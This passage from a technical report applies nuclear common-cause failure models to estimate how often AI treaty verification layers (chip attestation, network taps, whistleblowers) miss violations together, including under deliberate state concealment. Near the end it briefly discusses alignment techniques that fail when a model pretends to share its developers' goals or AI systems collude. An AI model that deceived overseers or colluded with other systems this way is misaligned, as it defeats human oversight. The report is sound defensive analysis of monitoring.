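Plants can test all the components in a group in the same session (*non-staggered* testing) or one at a time in different sessions (*staggered* testing). When a component fails a staggered test, the plant normally checks the others.

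Staggered tests find shared failures more often than single failures. Suppose an operator tests components A, B and C in turn. A fault in A alone can appear only in A's test, but a cause that disables all three could appear in any of the three tests in a cycle. Triple failures will therefore be overrepresented in the records by a factor of three, and double failures by a factor of two.

The formulas for staggered data correct for this by leaving out the extra weights:

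Q1 = α1q

Q2 = ½α2q

Q3 = α3q

With the 1998 values, Q3 is about 2.6% of a component's failure probability under the staggered formula and 7.2% under the non-staggered formula, so using the wrong formula puts Q3 off by a factor of nearly three.

Diesel generators show the problem in practice. American plants test them one at a time so that backup power stays available, and if one is out of action, the operators have to check the others within 24 hours. For failures to start, Degonish works from about 145 independent failures and one event that disabled a pair. That makes α2 about 0.0068, or 0.0087 after combining it with the generic values. If a generator fails to start on 0.222% of demands, the staggered formula puts the chance that both fail together at about 1.9 in 100,000, and the non-staggered formula doubles it to 3.8. (The paper's results table has 1.9 for both. Its non-staggered entries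 leave out the factor of two that its own formula includes.)

Common-cause event records don't normally include the testing scheme that produced them. An analyst can work out the scheme for diesel generators from the safety rules, but this is harder for other equipment. The generic values pool events from several kinds of equipment and testing.

A treaty body could avoid the problem by recording how it ran each trial. It would use the non-staggered formula if it tested all the layers at once on every trial violation, and the staggered formula if it started each trial with a single layer and tried the others only after a miss.

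### The generic values since 1998

The guide's values have changed considerably since 1998. The table gives the fraction of failure events that disabled every component in groups of two and in groups of three. Ma and colleagues compiled or calculated these values.

| Version | Failure data from | α2, group of two | α3, group of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 guide | 1980–1995 | 0.0470 | 0.0258 |
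| 2003 update | 1985–2003 | 0.0309 | 0.0072 |
| 2005 update | 1991–2005 | 0.0406 | 0.0087 |
| 2007 update | 1991–2007 | 0.0257 | 0.0058 |
| 2010 white paper | 1995–2005 | 0.0175 | 0.0059 |
| 2021 report | 1997–2015 | 0.0205 | 0.0047 |

The value for pairs has fallen by more than half, and the value for groups of three by more than 80%. Part of the drop is probably real, since the early years had so many more common-cause events that the analysts repeatedly moved the start of the data forward.

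Changes of method probably matter as well. Between the 1998 and 2003 versions, the value for pairs fell by a third, while the value for groups of three fell by nearly three-quarters. Upward conversion can greatly affect the value for groups of three, but it can't affect the value for pairs because there is no smaller group to convert from. The lower recommended conversion probability may therefore explain much of the difference, although the details of how the 1998 values were derived were never published.

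From 2007 onward, the database's published updates printed the 2007 values, but its software kept using the 2005 values. For pairs, the software started from 0.0406, while the reports showed 0.0257.

A single generic value also hides large differences between machines. In their 2026 paper, Ma and colleagues compare the generic alpha factors with separate ones for each type of component:

- pumps, generators and a miscellaneous group: about 40–70% lower
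- valves: 20–100% higher
- strainers, which filter debris out of cooling water: about two to three times higher

Strainers in the same water are exposed to the same debris, so the last result isn't surprising.

The cause of a failure matters about as much. The *causal alpha factor model* calculates a separate set of ratios for each group of causes. The ratios for design errors are 40–80% above the generic level, and those for environmental causes are about two to three times the generic level. The ratios for faults internal to a component, such as wear, are about half the generic level. In groups of two motor-driven pumps, 1.07% of all failures to start disable both pumps, compared with 3.47% of those with environmental causes.

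Wishart, Kiper and Beckton (2026), in *Review of the Causal Alpha Factor Method*, write that the causal model is meant to make risk estimates more accurate by including why components failed. The laboratory currently prefers the values for each component type. The causal ratios mix data from dissimilar machines, and the database's cause categories often don't match the faults that regulators need to assess.

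New data are also becoming scarce. Plants recorded 164 common-cause events in 1997–2001, or about 33 a year, but 13 in 2017–2020, or about three a year. Only two of those 13 disabled every component. Ma and colleagues expect good estimates to become harder to make. The laboratory scheduled an update for 2026 with data from 2011–2025.

### The three layers with nuclear numbers

The running example has three layers that each miss 10% of violations, so q is 0.1. With the 1998 values for three components, αt is 0.95 + 2 × 0.0242 + 3 × 0.0258, or 1.0758. The non-staggered formulas then give

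Q1 = 0.0883, Q2 = 0.0022, Q3 = 0.0072

A violation can escape all three layers because one cause defeats all of them, because one cause defeats a pair while the third misses for its own reason, or because all three miss separately. Adding these gives

joint miss ≈ Q3 + 3Q1Q2 + Q1³ = 0.0072 + 0.0006 + 0.0007 = 0.0085

Combined detection is therefore about 99.15%, compared with 99.9% under independence. Single causes that defeat all three layers account for about 85% of the joint misses. The next table repeats the calculation with the 2021 values (α2 = 0.0144, α3 = 0.0047) and with the staggered formula. All the results are illustrative, because the 10% miss probability for each layer and the use of nuclear ratios for treaty verification are both assumptions.

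| Generic values | Violations missed, non-staggered formula | Violations missed, staggered formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1998 guide | 0.85% | 0.38% |
| 2021 report | 0.27% | 0.16% |
| Independence | 0.10% | 0.10% |

Even the lowest estimate is 60% above the one that assumes independence. The estimates also vary with the choice of component type. With the 2021 values and the non-staggered formula, the joint miss probability is about 0.15% if the alpha factors are 70% lower, as they are for the most favourable types, and about 0.57% if they are three times as high, as they are for the worst strainers.

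The two sets of values also lead to different conclusions about whether adding layers is worthwhile. With the 2021 ratios for groups of six, going from three layers to six would cut the share of violations that every layer misses from 0.27% to about 0.035%. The 1998 guide's value for six components failing together is 0.0123, so causes that defeat all six layers would by themselves let through roughly 0.6–0.7% of violations, and doubling the number of layers would help very little. Which set is closer to the truth for AI layers depends on how often a cause that defeats three of them also defeats the rest, and that cannot be determined from nuclear data.

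### Whether the ratios transfer

The nuclear ratios come from similar machines that fail rarely and by accident. Verification layers are unlike one another, fail more often, and can be evaded deliberately. Some of these differences raise the estimate and others lower it.

Common-cause failure should be less likely among dissimilar components. The NRC describes the components in a common-cause group as usually similar in mission, manufacturer, maintenance and environment, and a whistleblower programme shares hardly any of these with a network tap. Nuclear analysts think that distance weakens the link even between machines of the same type. The ratios come from failures within single reactor units, and some analysts worry that applying them to equipment in different units at one site would be too conservative. The laboratory planned a study to measure this. A weaker link is even more plausible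 between a sensor and an interviewer than between two diesel generators in different units at the same plant.

That argument applies only to the parts that differ. As with the feedwater pumps, an analyst would have to check each layer for parts it shares with the others before treating it as separate.

Adjusting for the mix of causes would probably raise the estimate. Wear and other internal faults, which tend to affect one machine at a time, produced 2,855 of the 7,493 independent failures in the 1997–2015 data but only 61 of the 268 common-cause events. Software and inspection procedures don't wear out in that way, so AI verification layers are more likely to fail because of their design or the people running them. Using the ratios for design errors, which are 40–80% above the generic ones, would raise the chance of a joint miss in the running example from 0.27% to between 0.33% and 0.39%.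 But the ratios for human error are slightly below the generic ones, so the correction could be smaller.

Inexperience also pushes the estimate up, though by an unknown amount. By 1997 American operators had spent decades finding and fixing shared weaknesses, whereas a new verification regime would be closer to the years the analysts discarded. This is a reason to prefer the 1998 values for AI layers, even though they are out of date for reactors, but it isn't conclusive because new equipment also has more independent failures. An alpha factor is a ratio, so it falls over time only if shared failures decline faster than the rest. The value for pairs was slightly higher in the 2021 report than in the 2010 white paper.

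Shared software also raises the probability of joint failure, and the ratios may not capture this effect at all. For digital control systems, Ma and colleagues (2026) distinguish redundant copies of software failing together from a single digital failure that disables several other systems. They model the second kind explicitly as a dependency. The failure of a trusted cluster that analyses data from both taps and sensors would be of this second kind, so a ratio from pump failures should not be used to estimate the probability that the cluster accepts false records.

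Deliberate evasion raises the estimate as well.

The hardest difference to judge is that verification layers fail much more often than plant components. A diesel generator fails to start about once in 450 demands, while each layer in the example misses one violation in ten. Part of the effect is arithmetic. With the 1998 values, common causes make the failure of three such generators about 15,000 times as likely as independence predicts, but a joint miss by the three layers only 8.5 times as likely. When q is 10%, even independent layers would all miss the same violation fairly often, so shared causes have less room to multiply the total.

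The formulas also become less accurate as the miss probability rises, because they add probabilities as if two causes never struck the same layer at once. When a layer's miss probability is 10%, this understates it by about 1%, which hardly matters. But for a layer that is supposed to miss 50% of violations, the formulas describe one that misses only 47%.

We don't know whether the shared *fraction* of misses rises or falls with q. A tap that samples traffic will miss some violations because, by chance, the sample leaves out the revealing data. More misses of that kind would raise q without making the layers any more alike, and the nuclear ratios would then be too high. But a layer may also miss often because some violations are small or well disguised, and those would be harder for the other layers to detect too.

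The misses of the AI-text detectors discussed earlier had correlations of 0.18 and 0.27. The nuclear ratios imply a much lower correlation between two layers' misses, about 0.09 with the 1998 values and 0.025 with those from 2021. This suggests that when cases vary in difficulty, detectors' misses can be considerably more correlated than pump failures, though it is weak evidence about taps and whistleblowers.

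## Checklists that score dependence without failure data

New safety equipment has no failure records, but its designers still need a value for β. They usually get one by answering questions about how the redundant parts are built, run and tested, and converting the answers into a number. The same method could produce a β for AI verification layers today. The number would depend heavily on the weight of each question, and engineers mostly set those weights by judgement.

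### Grading a system on eight factors

In 1987 R. A. Humphreys published one of the first methods for setting β for a particular system instead of borrowing an industry average. The analyst grades the system on eight factors:

- design: separation, similarity, complexity and analysis
- operation: procedures and training
- environment: environmental control and testing

Experts judge how much weight each grade gets. Each factor contributes part of β, so engineers call this a partial beta method. *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Hoem and colleagues, 2015) gives the method's range as 0.01% to 30%.

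The Unified Partial Method (UPM), a later version from the 1990s, became the British nuclear industry's standard approach. It also has eight categories, but they include safety culture and how well people understand the system. Rowlands and El-Shanawany (2014), in *UK Experience of Developing Alpha Factors for Use in Nuclear PRA Models*, explain its appeal for Britain's advanced gas-cooled reactors, which are few in number and have many components that appear in no international database. When analysts tried to estimate alpha factors from the reactors' own records, the early results for three or more components failing together were all zero. That probably reflects the small number of reactors more than any immunity to such failures. With UPM, an analyst who understands the system can produce a β without operating data.

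The drawback is that, according to Rowlands and El-Shanawany, the developers based the weights on an analysis of electrical systems and discussions with engineers.

### From yes-or-no answers to β

Annex D of IEC 61508-6, part of the international standard for electronic safety systems, has a more detailed checklist. Rao, Castellanos-Ardila and Punnekkat (2024), in *A Proposal for Enhancing IEC 61508 Methodology for the β-Factor Estimation*, count 37 questions in the 2010 edition. The weights below come from a draft of the standard, IEC (1997).

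The analyst answers each question yes or no. A yes earns points in one or both of two columns, X and Y, and a no earns nothing. For sensors, some of the combined weights are:

- using different physical principles, such as pressure and temperature: 7.5 points
- routing the signal cables separately: 3 points
- having different people maintain each channel at different times: 2.5 points
- training maintenance staff to understand common-cause failures: 5 points
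- testing the system against heat, vibration, electrical interference and similar stresses: 20 points

The score is S = X + Y, and a table converts it to β.

| Score | β for control logic | β for sensors and actuators |
|---|---|---|
| 120 or more | 0.5% | 1% |
| 70 to 120 | 1% | 2% |
| 45 to 70 | 2% | 5% |
| Under 45 | 5% | 10% |

The two columns exist because automatic self-tests can sometimes catch a shared fault in one channel before it reaches the others. For failures that the self-tests detect, the score becomes X(Z + 1) + Y. Z runs from 0 to 2 and rises with the share of faults the tests catch and how often they run. In one of the draft's examples, X is 33.5 and Y is 25.5, which gives a score of 59 and a β of 2% for undetected failures. With Z at 2, the score for detected failures is 126 and β falls to 0.5%. This credit applies only if the plant can reach a safe state before the fault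 disables every channel, so a treaty regime that responds to a fault by asking for clarification would not qualify.

The sensor questions are worth 100 points in total, counting only one of two mutually exclusive answers about redundancy. Diversity and environmental testing have 20 points each, and the other six categories have 10 each. A sensor cannot reach 120 points without credit for self-tests, so β for undetected sensor failures is never below 2%.

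The steps in the table are a weakness. Going from 44.5 to 45 points cuts a sensor's β from 10% to 5%, while going from 70 to 100 changes nothing. Hauge and colleagues complain that an engineer can improve the separation between components without changing β at all. A worked example in the draft contains an error at one of these steps, listing a β of 2% for control logic that scores 44.5, where the draft's own table gives 5%. BETAPLUS, a related checklist, reduces the problem a little by allowing anything from 0 to 100% of the points for each question, according to Reliability, Maintainability and Risk's *Scoring Criteria for BETAPLUS Common Cause Model*.

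### Scoring two pairs of AI layers

Engineers have adapted these methods to new technology before. In *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method*, Shorthill, Bao and colleagues (2022) applied them to shared software failures in digital control systems and stressed the need to identify software-specific attributes. The example below adapts the IEC sensor questions to two pairs of layers: chip attestation with network taps, and chip attestation with whistleblowers. Its answers and results are illustrative.

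Nine of the 28 sensor questions have no useful counterpart in treaty verification. They cover:

- protection against excess voltage and current
- components rated well above their normal load
- operation within tested limits of temperature, humidity and vibration
- separation of power cables from signal cables
- off-site repair of circuit boards
- self-tests that identify which module to replace
- a ban on relocating cables and other parts
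- voting among larger groups of channels (two questions)

The remaining 19 questions are worth 81.5 points. The table rewords them for verification and keeps the original weights, which are in brackets.

| Topic | Adapted questions | Attestation and taps | Attestation and whistleblowers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separation | Do results reach the Verifier by separate routes (3)? Do separate computers analyse them (4)? Does the analysis happen in separately guarded buildings (3)? | 3 | 10 |
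| Similarity | Do the layers observe different things (7.5)? Do they avoid sharing a supplier (5.5)? | 13 | 13 |
| Shared staff | Do different people test each layer, with different methods (2)? Do different people run each layer (2.5)? Do rules forbid servicing both at once (3)? | 3 | 7.5 |
| Complexity and experience | Does each layer work without data from the other (1)? Do both use techniques proven for five years (2)? Have both worked for five years in similar conditions (3)? | 0 | 1 |
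| Access control | Do limits on access stop any one person from reaching both layers (3)? | 0 | 3 |
| Testing | Has an independent team tested both layers against all relevant attacks, to an agreed standard (20)? | 0 | 0 |
| Review and training | Has anyone analysed and removed shared causes (3)? Did design reviews consider them (3)? Do designers learn from every failure in use (4)? Does a failure trigger checks of similar parts (2)? Have designers (5) and operators (5) had training on shared causes? | 15 | 15 |
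| Total | 81.5 points available | 34 | 49.5 |

The checklist answers for attestation and taps assume that one trusted cluster analyses the data from both and that the same technicians service the equipment for both, though never on the same day. The taps come from a supplier with no ties to the chip maker. Whistleblowers talk to interviewers in another building, so the pair that includes them scores better on separation, staff and access. Both pairs get credit for design reviews, follow-up checks and the two kinds of training.

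Scaling the totals back to 100 gives

attestation and taps: 34 / 81.5 × 100 = 41.7, so β = 10%

attestation and whistleblowers: 49.5 / 81.5 × 100 = 60.7, so β = 5%

Two of the answers are easy to dispute. The supplier of the taps may depend on the factory that makes the AI chips, which would change that answer from yes to no. A government that had paid for a long red-team exercise might argue that the answer on testing should be yes.

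| Disputed answers | Attestation and taps | Attestation and whistleblowers |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 41.7, β = 10% | 60.7, β = 5% |
| Taps and chips share a supplier | 35.0, β = 10% | 60.7, β = 5% |
| Both layers have passed the tests | 66.3, β = 5% | 85.3, β = 2% |
| Shared supplier, and tests passed | 59.5, β = 5% | 85.3, β = 2% |

If attestation and taps each miss 10% of violations, about 1.8% of violations would escape both at a β of 10%, and about 1.4% at a β of 5%.

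The supplier answer doesn't change β, even though a shared supplier is a serious weakness. The access question has a weight of only 3, but a yes would raise attestation and taps to 45.4 points and halve their β. Without the rescaling, the tested whistleblower pair would have 69.5 points, half a point short of the next step, and its β would be 5% instead of 2%.

The weight of the testing question is especially hard to defend. IEC gave 20 points to tests against heat, damp and interference, and the example gives the same 20 points to tests against a hostile state. Passing a vibration test is good evidence that a sensor will survive vibration, but passing a red-team test is weaker evidence that it will survive an attacker, who can read the red team's report and try something else. IEC also strongly recommends that every category contribute at least 5% of the total score. Neither pair meets that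 condition before testing, because both score zero in the testing category.

None of the checklist's original questions covers an opponent who studies both channels in order to defeat them together. A single concealment programme could defeat both attestation and whistleblowers, but the checklist still gives that pair the lower β. An analyst could add a question about this, but would have to invent its weight.

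Using one β is also a problem when two layers have very different miss rates. Suppose a shared cause lets 0.5% of violations past both. That is 5% of the misses for a layer that misses 10% of violations, but only 1.25% for a layer that misses 40%. The IEC method is meant for channels that fail about equally often, which don't have this problem.

### Counting only the causes that two components share

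Partial alpha factors make more use of data. O'Connor's method separates failures by cause, as the causal alpha factor model does, so an analyst can leave out any cause that the components do not share. *Feasibility Study of Developing Alternative Common-Cause Failure Model for Event Assessment* (Ma, Knudsen and colleagues, 2021) tries the idea on 184 cases in which emergency diesel generators failed to start, four of which it counts as shared failures.

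| Cause group | All failures | Shared failures | Fraction of all failures (γ) | Partial alpha factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Component, such as wear | 100 | 2 | 0.543 | 0.020 |
| Design | 24 | 1 | 0.130 | 0.042 |
| Environment | 7 | 0 | 0.038 | 0 |
| Human | 40 | 1 | 0.217 | 0.025 |
| Other | 13 | 0 | 0.071 | 0 |

Here γ is the fraction of failures that could spread through a particular link between the components, such as a shared design. (This is a different γ from the one in the multiple Greek letter model.) The partial alpha factor is the fraction of those failures that did spread. Multiplying the two for each cause group and adding the results gives

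α2 = (0.543 × 0.020) + (0.130 × 0.042) + (0.217 × 0.025) = 0.022

This matches the ordinary alpha factor, 4/184, because identical generators share all five links. For two generators of different designs, the analyst would drop the design term, lowering α2 to 3/184, or 0.016. If different crews also ran them under different procedures, α2 would fall to 2/184, or 0.011. In the staggered-testing formula, α2 for a pair equals β.

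The data are sparse even for American reactors. Ma and colleagues found 25 shared diesel failures of all kinds in the database, spread over 16 possible causes, three of which had none. So they merged the causes into the five groups above, but two of those groups still have no shared cases of generators failing to start. A count of zero from seven failures does not prove that the environment never disables two generators together, so an analyst has to combine the counts with a prior estimate.

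For AI layers, every entry would be a guess, but the structure is still useful. Suppose 30% of the misses by attestation and by taps come from flaws in the software that analyses their data, and a fifth of those flaws defeat both layers. Another 20% come from operators' mistakes, a tenth of which affect both. If the layers share nothing else, β is 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 8%. Giving each layer its own analysis software, with unrelated flaws, would remove the first term and leave 2%. A critic can dispute any of the four numbers separately and easily see how changing it affects β. On the IEC checklist, separate analysis computers would earn 4 points whatever the quality of the software.

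Partial alpha factors still assume that the components fail equally often. Ma and colleagues also considered a "general dependency model", in which each component can have its own failure probability. That model would suit a tap and a whistleblower better, but they judged its data and software requirements impractical for reactor studies.

### How checklist values compare with field data

No data on shared hardware failures were available to calibrate the IEC weights, according to the 1997 draft, and Rao and colleagues could find no explanation of how the later edition's weights were set. The obvious test is to compare the results with failures in real equipment.

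Hauge and colleagues, mostly at the Norwegian research institute SINTEF, did much of the work for such a test. They reviewed about 12,000 maintenance reports from six Norwegian oil and gas installations, covering three to four years at each. In meetings of three to five days per installation, they classified each failure with the operators' specialists. They counted failures as shared if similar components failed from the same root cause and the failures were discovered at about the same time.

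Across seven groups of equipment, automatic monitoring missed 795 dangerous failures, 211 of which occurred in shared events. The recommended β values ranged from 11% for pressure safety valves to 20% for fire dampers. An industry handbook from 2013 gave 5–7% for the same groups.

The study did not score each installation on the IEC checklist, so it does not directly test the checklist's accuracy. But the checklist cannot give a β above 10% for sensors and valves, and all seven recommended values were higher. Even the worst possible answers would have given a β below the field average. Hauge and colleagues say that 10% may be too low for some facilities and several component types.

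Their definition of a shared failure may explain part of the gap. They counted two valves that failed together as a shared failure even if they were in different safety systems, which raises β. They tried to allow for this, and their recommended values are roughly half the raw proportion of failures in shared events. They also left out repeat failures from the same cause in different test periods, which lowers β.

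The choice of formula matters as well. Among level transmitters, 54 had dangerous failures, including 13 in three shared events that disabled nine, two and two transmitters. Three reasonable estimators gave three values of β for this one set of records:

- 24%, from dividing the 13 shared failures by all 54
- 13%, from treating every shared event as if it disabled only two transmitters
- 18%, from estimating the chance that a second transmitter fails when one has failed, assuming groups of nine

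Analysts who agree on every fact can therefore differ by a factor of nearly two. Analysts using a checklist for AI layers would probably differ more, because they would also disagree about the facts.

UPM seems to err in the other direction. Rowlands and El-Shanawany cite a study in which UPM gave significantly higher common-cause probabilities than the multiple Greek letter model did with plant data. They also cite a report, based partly on diesel generator records, which suggested that three of the UPM weights may need adjusting. A checklist may therefore be either too optimistic or too cautious.

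Rao and colleagues propose adding 33 questions to the checklist, many of them about people. They also replace the IEC conversion table with a formula that multiplies the score, as a fraction of its maximum, by a ceiling on β. The ceiling is 10% for an industry with a strong safety culture, 20% for a moderate one and 30% for a poor one. The formula avoids the table's abrupt steps, but a single judgement about safety culture can now triple β, and a Verifier and a Prover would be unlikely to agree on that judgement.

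Hauge and colleagues also kept the checklist, but they use it only to adjust the average β in the field data for each type of equipment. The adjustment is justified because some installations had no shared failures in a group of equipment where others had a great many. This is probably the best use of a checklist, but AI verification has no field average to adjust, so the checklist would have to supply the whole value of β.

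Diversity can also have a drawback that a checklist leaves out. Hauge and colleagues point out that technicians who look after many kinds of device get less practice with each one, so they may make more mistakes. In a treaty regime, buying unrelated monitoring equipment could lower β but raise each layer's own miss probability.

### Asking experts for the probability directly

Instead of using a checklist, an organiser can ask specialists to estimate the probability directly. In structured expert elicitation, the organiser and the experts agree on a precise question. The experts answer separately, each giving a best estimate and a range. The organiser then shares their reasons, lets them revise, and combines the answers. In some versions the experts also answer test questions whose answers the organiser already knows, and the estimates of those who do well get more weight.

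For attestation and taps, the organiser could ask, "Of 100 violations that get past attestation, how many would the taps also miss?" This avoids the problem of unequal layers because it concerns only the violations that attestation missed. The organiser can also specify that the violator is a capable state that has studied both layers, a case the IEC questions don't cover.

We can calculate β from an expert's estimate of how many violations the taps would miss out of 100 that got past attestation. If each layer misses 10% of all violations, an estimate of 10 corresponds to independence, about 12 to a β of 2%, 14 to a β of 5%, and 18 to a β of 10%. The IEC table's lowest and highest values for undetected sensor failures are 2% and 10%, a difference of only six violations in 100, and experts probably couldn't reliably tell 12 from 18. An estimate of 50 corresponds to a β of about 47%, far above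 any value the checklist can give.

Elicitation has its own problems. Few people know both chip security and treaty inspection, and many of them have read the same papers, so their errors may not be independent. Test questions are hard to write because nobody has yet tried to cheat on an AI treaty. The Norwegian data also give reason to be cautious about relying on judgement. According to Hauge and colleagues, earlier β values for the petroleum industry came mostly from expert opinion and nuclear figures, and the values in the 2013 handbook were about a quarter to a half of those they then recommended.

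### Overlaps without numbers, and false precision

A checklist can also record shared weaknesses without estimating probabilities. Dung and Mai (2026), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, do this for seven techniques meant to make AI systems safe. They check each technique against seven conditions in which it might fail, such as a model pretending to share its developers' goals or several AI systems colluding. Each cell of their table is marked "yes", "no" or "unclear".

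Still, the table shows that training a model on human ratings and training it on another AI's ratings share five of the seven failure conditions, so using both adds little protection. Debate, in which AI systems argue opposing sides before a human judge, and representation engineering, which adjusts a model's internal activity, share only one. Dung and Mai recommend more research on combining these two techniques.

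A count of overlaps can't show how often two techniques would fail together. Debate and representation engineering share one failure condition, which is that a model may carry the lessons of its safety training into new situations in a dangerous way. They make a strong pair if this is rare, but will often fail together if it is common. Disagreements also remain when the numbers are left out. Dung and Mai's table marks iterated amplification as safe from deception and collusion, while their text describes it as possibly prone to both.

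Critics object that scored checklists turn guesses into a number that looks like a measurement. A negotiator who hears that β is 5% may not realise that the figure depends on one contested answer about testing, or that nobody documented why that question has a weight of 20. Defenders usually reply that every estimate of combined detection assumes something about dependence. Multiplying the miss probabilities amounts to setting β to zero, which is just as precise and harder to justify. A checklist at least lets the two sides find the answers they disagree on and see which of them matter.

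That defence works well for the answers but poorly for the weights. In the example, the checklist usefully showed that the dispute over testing could halve β. It also made the dispute over suppliers seem unimportant, but only because of how IEC had weighted and grouped the points. A treaty body that published a range for β would therefore also need to publish the answers and weights behind it. If two layers each miss 10% of violations, a β range of 2% to 30%, from the lowest result in the example to Humphreys's maximum, would mean that between 1.2% and 3.5% of violations escape both.

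## Causes that defeat some layers but not all

A checklist can raise or lower β, but every value of β describes a shared cause that defeats all the layers at once. A host state that tries unusually hard to conceal a violation would make each layer more likely to miss it, but some layers could still detect it. The state might coach its engineers before interviews, stall requests for access and pad its declared workloads so that the tap records look ordinary. An engineer could still reveal the violation, and a sampled record could still fail to match.

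Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, distinguish sudden shocks from causes, such as heat and vibration, that raise the stress on components over a period. A long concealment programme is more like the second kind, but the mathematics of shocks still suits it because a violation either takes place under the extra stress or doesn't.

### Shocks that reach particular layers

Marshall and Olkin (1966), in *A Multivariate Exponential Distribution*, considered two components, A and B, exposed to three independent streams of random shocks. Some shocks destroy only A, some destroy only B, and some destroy both, as when an exploding jet engine wrecks the engine next to it. If the shocks arrive at rates λA, λB and λAB, the probability that A is still working at time s and B at time t is

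exp[−λA s − λB t − λAB max(s, t)]

The larger of the two times appears because both components last only if no joint shock occurs before then. Three components need seven streams of shocks: one for each component, one for each pair and one for all three.

Marshall and Olkin also allowed for shocks that a component might survive, and got the same formula. So you can't tell from the components' lifetimes whether the shocks were frequent and weak or rare and fatal. Every later version of the model has the same problem.

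For a treaty, the timing of a shock matters less than whether it is present when the violation happens. Suppose corrupted analysis software defeats both chip attestation and network taps in 2% of violations, and another cause defeats both of those layers and personnel reporting in 0.5%. Independent causes raise each layer's total miss rate to 10%. All the figures for AI layers in this section are illustrative. About 0.75% of violations then escape all three layers. The beta-factor model gives 2.5% if the analyst counts the corrupted software as a shared cause, and 0.59% if the analyst does not.

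The drawback is the number of probabilities that somebody has to supply. There are seven for three layers and 63 for six.

### Shocks that weaken every layer

William Vesely adapted the idea to nuclear plants in 1977, according to *Computational problems with binomial failure rate model and incomplete common cause failure* (Kvam, 1993). In his *binomial failure rate model*, every shock reaches every component, and each component then fails with the same probability p, independently of the others. Components can also fail on their own. However many components there are, the model needs only three parameters: the rate of shocks, p and the rate of individual failures.

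The binomial failure rate model soon proved a poor fit for some real data. Atwood (1980), in *Estimators for the Binomial Failure Rate Common Cause Model*, tried it on control rods, which slide into a reactor to shut it down. The records covered eight American reactors with 177 or 185 rods each, and included four shared events that affected two, two, three and 96 rods. Fitting all four events with a single value of p, the chance that a shock affects any given rod, gives about 0.15. A typical shock should then have affected about 26 rods, which is far from the number in any of the four events. Atwood calculated that if one model had produced all four, the probability of so uneven a pattern would be about 5 × 10⁻⁴⁹. The plant had suggested that the largest event might have been caused by oil leaking past 96 independent seals, but Atwood didn't believe that was a coincidence.

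The shocks in Vesely's version of the model are *non-lethal*, meaning any component may survive them. Atwood's extension adds *lethal shocks*, which defeat every component with certainty. Even the extended model doesn't quite describe the 96-rod event, because nearly half of that reactor's rods were unaffected. The event looks more like a non-lethal shock with a much higher p than the others.

These models use rates of rare failures per hour. Verification layers miss violations often, so the version below uses probabilities for a single violation. It has four parameters:

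- a, the probability that a layer misses for a reason of its own
- μ, the probability that a non-lethal shock, such as a strong concealment effort, accompanies the violation
- p, the probability that this effort defeats a layer that would otherwise have detected the violation
- ω, the probability of a lethal shock, such as a spy who hands the state the complete verification plan

Under a strong effort, each layer misses with probability s = a + (1 − a)p. For n similar layers,

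joint miss = ω + (1 − ω)[μsⁿ + (1 − μ)aⁿ]

If μ is zero, this reduces to the beta-factor model, with ω equal to βq. Unlike ω, the new term μsⁿ shrinks as layers are added, though more slowly than it would under independence.

### A state that sometimes hides harder

Suppose the host state makes a strong concealment effort in 10% of violations, and the Verifier doesn't know which ones. Each of three layers then misses with probability 0.55. In the other 90% of cases, each misses with probability 0.05. There are no lethal shocks. The average miss probability is still the 10% of the running example:

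0.1 × 0.55 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.1

The layers are independent once the level of effort is fixed, so

joint miss = 0.1 × 0.55³ + 0.9 × 0.05³ ≈ 0.0168

This is almost 17 times the 0.001 expected if the layers missed independently. The same calculation for two layers gives 0.0325, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.25 between their misses.

The layers' misses are dependent only because each miss makes it more likely that the state is making a strong effort. Before any layer's result is known, the chance of a strong effort is 10%. If attestation misses the violation, that chance rises to 55%, and the probability that the taps also miss rises from 10% to 32.5%. If both miss, the chance of a strong effort is 93%, and the probability that personnel reporting also misses is about 52%.

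A beta factor of about 0.27 gives the same miss probabilities for single layers and pairs as the hidden-state model. But the probability that all three layers miss is about 0.0276 (0.0274 with the exact formula), roughly 65% higher than in the hidden-state model. The general limits described earlier for three layers with known pairwise correlations allow for such a gap, and here it occurs between two ordinary models that an analyst might reasonably choose.

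Other assumptions about the hidden state fit the same pairwise results. If strong concealment efforts occur in 30% of cases but make each layer miss only about a third of the time, the probability that all three layers miss is about 0.011, assuming the layers catch nearly everything else. If such efforts occur in 3% of cases and defeat each layer 95% of the time, the probability is about 0.026. Tests on pairs of layers therefore can't show how common strong concealment is or how often it defeats each layer.

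Testing three layers together would distinguish these cases, but it wouldn't show what happens with more layers. The next table adds a model with lethal shocks in 0.5% of violations. In about 13% of the remaining violations, a strong effort raises each layer's miss probability from about 4% to about 45%. This model matches the original hidden-state example for one, two and three layers.

| Number of layers | Independent | Hidden state | Hidden state with lethal shocks | Beta factor (β = 0.27) |
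|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 3.25% | 3.25% | 3.25% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.68% | 1.68% | 2.76% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 0.92% | 1.03% | 2.72% |
| 6 | 0.0001% | 0.28% | 0.61% | 2.72% |

Even unlimited trials on three similar layers could not distinguish the two hidden-state models, because three measured rates can't determine four parameters. Yet the models' predictions for six layers differ by a factor of two. In the model with only the hidden state, each further layer removes about 45% of the remaining misses, so building more layers is worthwhile. In the model that adds a β of 0.27, even the fourth layer contributes almost nothing.

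### Joining the layers with a copula

Concealment probably varies by degree. *Extended Common Load Model* (2017), a report for Sweden's nuclear regulator, describes one way to represent this. A common load acts on all the components, and each one fails if the load exceeds its resistance. The load has a base part, which accounts for failures of a few components, and an extreme part, which accounts for failures of many. In a treaty, the load would be how well the state hides the violation, and the resistance would be how well each layer detects it.

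A *copula* is a more general tool for the same purpose. All possible violations can be ranked by how hard they are for attestation to detect, from 0 for the hardest to 1 for the easiest, and ranked separately for taps and for personnel reporting. A layer that misses 10% of violations misses those ranked below 0.1. The copula, C, describes how the three rankings are related. C(u₁, u₂, u₃) is the probability that a violation ranks below u₁ for attestation, below u₂ for taps and below u₃ for personnel reporting. The joint miss probability in the running example is therefore C(0.1, 0.1, 0.1).

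If the rankings are unrelated, C is just the product of the three numbers, which gives 0.001. Three common alternatives are:

- the *Gaussian copula*, which takes three correlated values from a normal distribution and converts them to ranks
- the *Student t copula*, which also divides all three values by one shared random number, so that now and then they all become extreme together
- the *Clayton copula*, which makes the rankings agree most closely on the hardest violations

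The Clayton copula has a simple formula:

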